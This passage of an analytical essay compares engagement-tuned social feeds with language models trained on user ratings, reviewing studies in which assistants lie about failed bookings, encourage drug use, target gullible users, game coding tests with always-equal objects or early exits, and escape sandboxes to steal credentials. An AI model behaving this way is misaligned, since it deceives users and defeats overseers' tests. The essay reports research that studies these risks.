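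Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, so for every 100 such posts in a chronological feed there were about 59 in a ranked one. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout, the normal figure would have been 59/0.76, or about 78, and ranking would have reduced untrustworthy content by only 22%. This is a rough estimate, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and a surge in election misinformation could mean that the true effect of the changes was larger than 24%. Bagchi and colleagues also cite claims by Facebook employees that the company withdrew the measures for the sake of growth. If so, Facebook again chose a feed based on its metric, as it had with the model that detected posts "bad for the world".

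Much of the argument about YouTube has been about "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with bots that copied the viewing histories of real people. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history, while the other three followed recommendations, for example by always choosing the top video in the sidebar.

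The researchers did this for 125 histories, most of them from people who watched far-right channels. On average, the bots that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan than the ones the real person had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The bots' videos also did not become more extreme over the 60 steps. When a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

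This is good evidence against rabbit holes on YouTube in 2021 and 2022, but YouTube had substantially changed its algorithm in 2019, and the bots cannot show what it did before then. A bot that picks at random from thirty suggestions also differs from a person who always picks the most inflammatory one. And years of earlier recommendations may have partly shaped the real person's tastes, but the comparison counts that influence as the person's own preference.

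### Whether people want what they engage with

The most useful of these studies for the precedent compares what people engage with to what they say they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 Twitter users' ranked timelines and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

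The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall (by 0.06), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets (by 0.18). Milli and colleagues had expected ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their feeds bring users back. People did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

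Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the anger. It also reduced partisanship and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want therefore has a different flaw from ranking by clicks.

People may also regret how long they spend on these apps. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 Americans. They paid some to use social media less for about three weeks, and those people kept using it less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if use is a habit. Others got a tool for limiting their own future use and used the apps substantially less, which suggests that they had been spending more time there than they wanted to. The economists estimated that self-control problems account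 for 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on their economic model, and they didn't vary the ranking, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 31% a chronological feed would remove.

### From exposure to attitudes

Two more experiments test whether changing what people see changes what they think. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the content Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like site with real videos and real recommendations, and made the recommendations either balanced or slanted. Participants chose what to watch and watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

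| Experiment | People | Time | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | Ranked to chronological | None significant |
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* | 23,377 | 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | None on eight measures |
| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 | 23 minutes | Slanted or balanced recommendations | Limited |
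| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 | 7 days | Hostile posts moved down | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 | 7 days | Hostile posts moved up | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Chronological to ranked | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on issues and news |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Ranked to chronological | None significant |

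The degrees come from a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel toward a group from 0 to 100. Gauthier and colleagues also found that neither switch changed hostility between parties or how satisfied people were with their lives.

Studies that take people off a platform altogether have found more effects. In 2018 Allcott and other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, which lowered an index of political polarization by 0.16 standard deviations and raised wellbeing by 0.09. It also left people knowing less about the news, and a later deactivation study, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, had a similar result. But deactivation removes friends' photographs, groups, event invitations and advertisements along with the ranking, so it cannot show which of them caused the change.

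### How much the null results rule out

In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta presented the 2020 experiments as further support for its position that there is little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, objected that some people were reading too much into the results, taking them to clear social media of blame for rewarding divisive content.

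The 2020 experiments could detect small effects, so sample size is not their main weakness. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2/n) standard deviations, and an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times that size. That is 0.04 standard deviations with 10,000 people per group and 0.21 with 360 per group, which is roughly what Piccardi and colleagues had in their test of moving hostile posts down. Asking people the same questions beforehand lowers both figures. A companion experiment in the 2020 project removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds and detected a small drop in news knowledge, of about 0.07 standard deviations.

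The bigger doubt is whether such an experiment captures the total effect of social media. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, raised this doubt in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*. By his account, the 2020 experiments cut one person's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for a month and a half, without changing what that person's friends and family saw. He adds that Facebook had already reduced partisan content before the experiments took place. He guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would measure.

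Dislike between American partisans has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in forty years, and the experiments rule out effects larger than about 0.03. If the total effect is 10 or 20 times what the experiments measure, it could be as large as 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or between a quarter and a little over half of the growth. Cunningham says the results are even consistent with social media having caused all of the growth, which would require a multiplier of about 37, but he doesn't think it did. Polarization was rising for twenty years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 has been among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar rise.

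Gauthier and colleagues offer another reason why switching a ranked feed off might have no effect. People who moved to X's ranked feed started to follow more conservative activists. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years has already made such choices about whom to follow, and turning the ranking off does not undo them. Lack of data is unlikely to explain why switching on and switching off had different results, because the switch-off comparison had three times as many people.

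The change in whom people follow is also the result in these experiments that comes closest to Russell's worry that a feed will change its users. But his argument requires that these users then click more, which Gauthier and colleagues did not test.

Meta had no power to suppress the 2020 project's findings, but Michael Wagner, the professor the project asked to assess the collaboration, thought Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

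### How far the positive results reach

The positive results are no more reliable. Piccardi and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the effect of moving hostile posts down runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. They equate the measured change to about three years' growth in hostility between American partisans, but they measured it the day after the experiment and not again. Moving hostile posts down also made people less angry and less sad while they scrolled, but this effect had gone by the final survey. They ran the experiment in the summer of a presidential election, with people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and an expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalizing from those conditions.

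Piccardi and colleagues also designed the change to people's feeds themselves. Their extension removed 91% of the hostile posts people would otherwise have seen, a far bigger change than a switch between ordinary ranking systems would make. The experiment therefore shows that exposure to hostile posts affects how people feel about the other party, but not how much of that effect X's ranking produces.

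Gauthier and colleagues found that actual ranking changed attitudes, but the changes were among the 24% of participants who had chosen the chronological feed before the study began. They were older and more educated than the rest, and perhaps more sensitive to a feed they had chosen to avoid. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured traits but could not adjust for temperament. Most of the effect seems to have been among Republicans and independents. The estimate of 0.12 standard deviations is also more likely to be too high than too low, because small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects.

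Together, the experiments make it unlikely that ranking by itself causes large changes in the average user's politics within a few months. They don't show whether years of ranking across a whole society have done so. Liu and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), that they could not rule out that YouTube radicalizes people, because they had not tested long exposure or especially susceptible groups.

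### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts have also considered harm to susceptible users. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user and awarded $6 million. The claim was that the companies had designed their services to be addictive and had damaged her health. Campaigners welcomed the verdict (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies were appealing by mid-July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

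A civil jury decides whether one plaintiff's claim is more likely true than not, based on the evidence the lawyers present. Unless a higher court overturns it, the verdict establishes that the companies were legally responsible for harm to this plaintiff. It does not show how many other people the services have harmed. App design also includes notifications, autoplay and endless scrolling, so a finding about addictive design does not isolate the effect of ranking.

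The verdict and the null results can still both be right. Suppose a feed made one user in a thousand worse off by one standard deviation, which would be a million people on a platform with a billion users, and had no effect on anyone else. The average would change by 0.001 standard deviations, far too little for any of these experiments to detect.

### What the precedent needs

The precedent requires that selection can raise a metric and that some of the increase comes by a route nobody planned. It does not require anyone's opinions to change. The experiments support the first requirement well, at least for individual users, and leave little doubt that ranking changes what people see. The best candidate for an unplanned route comes from the political tweets in Milli and colleagues' study. Users rated the political tweets selected by engagement ranking below those in their chronological timelines,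 and it is hard to believe that Twitter set out to pick political tweets that people liked less.

However, these researchers compared a finished ranking system with a chronological feed or with an altered version of itself. They didn't vary how long or how strongly a company had selected for engagement, so they couldn't check whether the angry tweets became more common as selection went on. The field experiments are therefore better evidence of the effects of tuned feeds than of how tuning produced those effects.

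Doubt about harm therefore weakens the warning about recommenders more than it weakens the case for the mechanism. Even if every null result on attitudes is correct, a feed could still have learned to hold people's attention in ways its designers never intended.

A sceptic can reply that, on this account, the mechanism is real but its effects are minor. Companies have tuned Facebook and YouTube for well over a decade, with thousands of engineers and billions of users, yet an experiment with more than 20,000 people on each platform detected no change in what they believed. The sceptic would therefore expect tuning to make assistants somewhat more annoying, and would consider recommenders a poor precedent for danger.

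The sceptic is right that people who cite recommenders as proof that tuned systems reshape minds are going beyond the evidence. But a fifth of someone's time on Facebook is also an effect on that person, and if Allcott, Gentzkow and Song are even roughly right, people would rather have spent a good deal of their social media time on something else.

The null results also come from systems that choose among posts and videos made by other people. Assistants write their own text and can act through tools, and the history of feeds doesn't show how dangerous those abilities are. Evidence that tuned assistants are dangerous has to come from assistants themselves.

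## Laboratory experiments: training language models on simulated users and on tool tasks

The field experiments on feeds compared finished systems. In the laboratory, researchers can check after each round of training whether a behaviour has become more common, but the users are usually simulated by language models.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an assistant on ratings from its own users instead of paid raters. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and gave it four kinds of conversation. In "therapy-talk", a user struggling with something like gambling or drinking is tempted to give in. In "booking-assistance", a user wants a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool returns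 an error that only the assistant can see. In "action-advice", a user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication, and then decides. In "political-questions", the user's wording reveals their opinions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 130,000 opening situations so that none would repeat within a run.

In most conversations, another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. GPT-4o-mini did the rating in action-advice, where Llama was not realistic enough. The researchers used the probability the model gave to each rating:

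reward = Σ k × P(rating = k), for k = 1 to 10

A simulated user equally likely to give a 6 or a 9 would produce a reward of 7.5. The researchers labelled the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the lowest-scoring sixteenth "thumbs down", and discarded the rest. They trained the assistant on the labelled conversations with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples without needing two answers to the same question. The updated assistant then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

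Before training, the assistant almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The assistant told a chef with a history of heroin addiction that a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It told a couple that it had booked their anniversary dinner when the booking had failed, although the error message included a warning not to give false information. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and it praised Stalin to a user who had asked whether violence was sometimes necessary in politics.

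These behaviours raised the reward and grew as selection continued, though nobody had told the assistant to lie or to encourage drug use. That meets the definition of emergent optimization better than anything in the research on feeds. However, the researchers chose simulated users who would reward such replies. Training still produced them surprisingly easily, given that KTO explores only through random variation in what the model already writes. The researchers saw the same pattern with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

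Action-advice comes closest to Russell's worry about systems that change their users. Simulated users who went ahead with the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the assistant received more reward when it changed what users did, and it learned to leave out the risks. The researchers also tried giving credit over as many as ten turns of conversation, but training became unstable and produced little more harm than with one or two turns. They expect training over many turns to become more dangerous as training methods improve.

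### How a model learned to single out 2% of users

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for booking-assistance, where no user can see the error, but many people would prefer honest advice from a therapist. Williams and colleagues therefore reran therapy-talk with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that endorsed their harmful plans. The other 98% preferred appropriate advice. The assistant could read notes about each user, similar to those a commercial chatbot's memory feature stores. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

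After training, the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved normally with everyone else. In one example, it was given nearly the same case twice. Mateo, a simulated user, has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and he wants to control his anger. The assistant praised his courage and offered to help him explore the causes when the notes called him independent, but when they called him gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

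Invented ratings help explain the result. Suppose honest advice earns 8 from an ordinary user and 5 from a gameable one, while endorsing the harmful plan earns 2 from the ordinary user and 9 from the gameable one. The average rating is 7.94 if the model gives everyone honest advice, 2.14 if it endorses the plan for everyone, and 8.02 if it endorses the plan only for the gameable 2%. The gain over honesty is 0.08 points, which a developer comparing average ratings could easily overlook. But training uses the ratings of individual conversations, and with a gameable user, endorsement earns 4 points more than honest advice.

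A model can exploit this only if it can tell which users are gameable. With these ratings, endorsing a harmful plan gains 4 points if the user is gameable and loses 6 if not, so it raises the expected rating only when the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 60%. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue must be about 74 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to 60%. The clues in the experiment's notes were very clear.

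Williams and colleagues tested other clues in experiments where half the users were gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned to target the gameable users even faster than before. When nothing distinguished users at the start and the assistant had to judge from their replies, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. It remains unclear whether a model could find a 2% minority from such weak clues.

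*On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a LessWrong post about the work, argues that the number of gameable users in the training data matters more than their share. A language model can discuss Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. By that reasoning, a product with 100 million users would provide plenty of examples for a model to learn from even if only 2% of them were gameable. Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

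### Why the fixes and the standard tests failed

Mixing in examples from two public safety datasets did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training and remove the ones it judged harmful worked somewhat better, and often reduced harmful behaviour. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, with instructions that included a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. One version used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. No version was clearly the best.

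In the booking-assistance task, the veto stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. After the tool failed, the assistant didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The user may never discover this manipulation, whereas they would eventually have discovered a lie about a booking. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole, because the incentive to manipulate remains after each fix and the behaviour returns in a subtler form.

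The veto failed in therapy-talk for a different reason. The judge was good at detecting harmful conversations, and the ones it let through were mostly borderline, but the assistant trained on them still became harmful. The researchers suspect that slightly more indulgent replies kept scoring higher than slightly less indulgent ones, and that the model extrapolated from this. If so, removing every harmful example from the training data would not be enough to prevent a model from becoming harmful.

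A 2026 follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, also used a therapy-talk environment with simulated interactions. Training again produced models that encouraged substance abuse or gave politically sycophantic answers. Whether safety training reduced or increased this behavior depended on the environment's design.

Williams and colleagues then gave their trained models three standard tests, on which higher scores are worse. The first measures how far a user's stated opinion sways the model's answers to quiz questions. The second checks whether the model praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claims to like it. The third measures how often the model completes a sentence in a toxic way.

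| Model | Sycophancy on quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model, because the test questions don't include notes describing the user as gullible. The booking model's scores did not change, because the tests look for behaviour such as flattering someone's poem, which has little to do with lying about a failed booking. The model trained on therapy-talk with added safety examples had the best scores in the table, so a developer who relied on these tests would have chosen it as the safest, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy-talk.

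Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable alternative. When the researchers asked the model to give its reasoning before each reply, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user, but the model concluded that they were wrong.

### Training to win customers, voters and readers

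*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win competitions for the approval of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different persona, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions.

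They measured the benefit by having each trained model compete against its untrained version, where 50% of the audience's choices would be a tie. They measured the cost by asking GPT-4o to check the messages for problems, such as claims that contradicted the product description. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and problem | Qwen's gain over 50%, in points | Qwen's messages with the problem | Llama's gain over 50%, in points | Llama's messages with the problem |
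|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

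Nine of the ten problem rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail absent from the product description. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Most of the changes in the rates were small, however. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation cited in the abstract amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

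It is less clear that the models won because they became less truthful. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57%, the largest increase in the sales task, while its win rate rose by only 0.08 points. Llama won more readers on social media while producing less disinformation. El and Zou report a strong correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each case compares just three versions of a model.

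Selection may not explain the whole increase either. Picking the better of two messages can at most double how often a given kind of message appears, and Qwen's disinformation rate nearly tripled. The counts are small, so chance could account for some of this, but fine-tuning itself may also have made the model less accurate. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help show whether fine-tuning had this effect.

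El and Zou checked part of the simulation against real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and the participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulated customers shared real people's taste in sales pitches, but the test did not measure whether people preferred the trained version because of false claims.

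### Gaming the tests that grade code

Coding tasks need no simulated user, because the reward comes from tests. A model can earn that reward by solving the problem or by getting the tests to pass without solving it.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often finished models choose the second option. They took standard coding problems and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any errors they found in the tests. A model that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so every pass counts as cheating.

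OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of problems taken from large real-world software projects when one expected answer in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on 2.9% of shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or created an object that compared as equal to anything.

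Cheating rates depended heavily on the set-up. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, rewording the instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the larger problems, giving it a way to stop and ask for human help lowered the rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but also made the models worse at honest work. Newer models still cheat on impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model, lists rates of 37.5% and 20.0% for that model under two conditions, the lowest of the models compared.

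ImpossibleBench measures how often a model cheats but not where it learned to cheat. To study where cheating comes from, researchers have to train models on tests that can be gamed. Anthropic did this in a November 2025 study with coding tasks from its real training, and reported that models that learned to game the tests also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Other researchers could not use Anthropic's models or tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

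The researchers left three loopholes in a set of difficult programming problems. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, rewrite the test report to say "passed", or use an object that passed any equality check against the expected answer. In one set of runs, the prompt described these tricks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway, at most settings of the KL penalty meant to keep a model close to its original behaviour. In two comparisons, a stronger penalty coincided with more runs in which the model's reasoning described an honest attempt while its code used a trick.

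In other runs, the models' only source of information about the tricks was a set of about 70,000 synthetic documents, and they hardly ever used the tricks unprompted before reinforcement learning. Two models from the open Olmo family then learned to use them during reinforcement learning, but two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did not. The GPT-OSS models may have failed because reinforcement learning has few examples to reinforce when a model almost never tries a behaviour.

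Test-gaming was therefore easy to reproduce, but the wider misbehaviour was not. In the runs from this second set where the models learned the tricks, a combined misbehaviour score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of it came from a single evaluation, in which the models framed a colleague 15% to 65% of the time. Yudelson and Ivanov got a similar result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), when they trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on varied coding tasks with loopholes. Both models also gamed tests in new environments that were built differently.

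How far the habit spreads depends on the model and the prompt. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes versions of GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B fine-tuned on examples of exploits. When asked to look for new kinds of exploit, each model found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models used a loophole almost 100% of the time in training, when the prompt contained a sentence hinting at it. They almost never used it after the researchers removed that sentence.

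In the largest of these experiments, Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment and stole credentials to get hold of an answer key. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorized attack. But the trained model appeared well behaved wherever there was no obvious grader to satisfy, so, like the therapy-talk model, it would have passed many ordinary evaluations.

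### How far simulated users can be trusted

The feedback experiments show that models can learn these behaviours when users reward them, but not how often real users would do so. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that booking tools don't always fail and that harmful choices don't usually turn out well, and they say their aim was to show what can happen. Their argument depends on at least a few real users rewarding harmful replies, which is plausible. Someone who believes a booking has gone through has good reason to click thumbs-up, and may not learn that it failed until they reach the restaurant.

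Simulated users also have weaknesses. *OdysSim* (2026) describes training models to imitate people, with another model as judge. Some learned to produce what the judge rewarded instead of behaving more like people, and in one task their replies shrank to phrases such as "I'm okay". An assistant trained with a flawed simulator may learn behavior that the simulator rewards but no real person would. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the same Llama model usually played both the assistant and the user, so the ratings may partly reflect the model's bias toward its own style.

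This matters outside the laboratory because developers can use simulated users to prepare real products. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes training assistants on simulated users before real people try them, and the quality of the resulting assistants depended on the simulator. A developer who does this could introduce the behaviours in these experiments before any real person uses the product.

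Commercial training also has safeguards that the experiments lack. Developers combine user ratings with other rewards and test a model before release. Those checks can fail, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025, but the laboratory results don't show how often. Meta and the coding company Cursor have tuned models on reactions from real users, which is a more direct test than the laboratory experiments.

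### What a ranker could have learned

A recommender could learn to treat a vulnerable minority differently because its main function is to tailor choices to each user. If some people keep watching gambling videos, a feed can show them more while everyone else sees cookery videos, and it can often use years of viewing history to identify them. A feed could also show posts that agree with a user's politics or omit posts that warn about a drug. It could even discourage someone from attending a film festival by showing them a complaint about subtitles, if somebody had posted one.

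A ranker could show false sales claims only if sellers wrote them. It could favour the seller who exaggerates, but it could not add "silicone" to an honest description. It would be even less able to produce the lie about the anniversary dinner, since no catalogue contains a confirmation of that couple's reservation. Gaming a test suite has no real equivalent for a ranker, because it cannot edit the program that counts its clicks.

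Recommenders and assistants also differ in what filtering can prevent. If a platform removes a harmful video from its catalogue, the recommender cannot show it, whatever the training rewards. An assistant can still write a harmful reply after similar conversations have been removed from its training data. In therapy-talk, where the veto failed, the assistant learned to write such replies from conversations that had passed the filter.

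## Live experiments: assistants tuned on the reactions of real users

A few companies have published accounts of tuning language models on the behavior of real users. Each company chose what to disclose, but most accounts include faults as well as gains, some in enough detail to trace a fault to its cause.

### Selecting for longer chats and return visits

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test on the app using GPT-J, a small language model, fine-tuned on novels. Each time a user sent a message, the model wrote four replies, and the user saw the one that a reward model scored highest. The researchers did not retrain GPT-J on the scores.

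The reward model learned from implicit feedback in millions of logged chats. One version predicted whether the user would send another message, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and a third predicted whether both would happen. Each version went to a separate group of new users for thirty days, and another group used the chatbot with no reward model.

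| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing among four replies is weak selection, but it still raised retention by almost a third. The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention, so a company that wanted users to come back but measured conversation length would have picked the wrong version.

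Irvine and colleagues also trained reward models on explicit feedback, in the form of star ratings, but these lengthened conversations by only 1% to 10%. About 84% of ratings gave the maximum four stars, which probably left little to learn from. The comparison somewhat favours the first behavioural model, though, because it was built to predict something close to conversation length.

The results cover only how much people used the app, not how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones, so the reason retention rose is unknown.

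### Training on hearts

Meta has run a similar test on Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant, and this time the researchers looked at what the model wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained the model on the heart reactions users can leave by pressing and holding a reply. Users leave one on about 0.1% of messages.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with return visits. Users who gave hearts to a ten percentage point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These correlations may not be causal, since people who already like the product may both leave more hearts and come back more often. Still, retention influenced the choice of reward, even though the model never trained on retention.

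A heart is explicit feedback, because the person who leaves it is deliberately giving a judgement. Han and colleagues nevertheless call hearts an "implicit" signal, and they cite the use of clicks and views in recommenders as an inspiration. Their training data mixed explicit and implicit feedback, because a reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even though most people who leave no heart have expressed no opinion.

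The researchers trained a reward model on a million of these examples, with hearts oversampled to make up 10%, to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. They checked it against ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained for hearts. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart rates that Meta had seen in live tests. Meta could therefore predict before a release whether users would leave more hearts or fewer.

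They then used the reward model to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, combining three rewards: helpfulness as judged by paid raters, safety, and hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and trained on the best, with a KL penalty to limit its drift. They trained three models, with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3. In an A/B test, each model then received at least a million prompts from real users.

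| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In a million prompts, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts, the moderate model 1,097 and the aggressive model 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate model runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts, so its true gain could be tiny. The calculation treats prompts as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The aggressive model's gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

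The helpfulness scores, which come from a second reward model that predicts raters' opinions, fell by about 4% and 16%. Han and colleagues think some trade-off like this is unavoidable, because training effort used to increase hearts can't be used for anything else.

### The goodbyes

The aggressive model began ending chats before the user had finished, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

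People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the assistant then learned to write farewells.

This fault is the opposite of the usual worry about engagement, that assistants will ask questions to keep people typing. Meta had no reason to want an assistant that ends conversations early, so it is very unlikely that anyone designed the behaviour.

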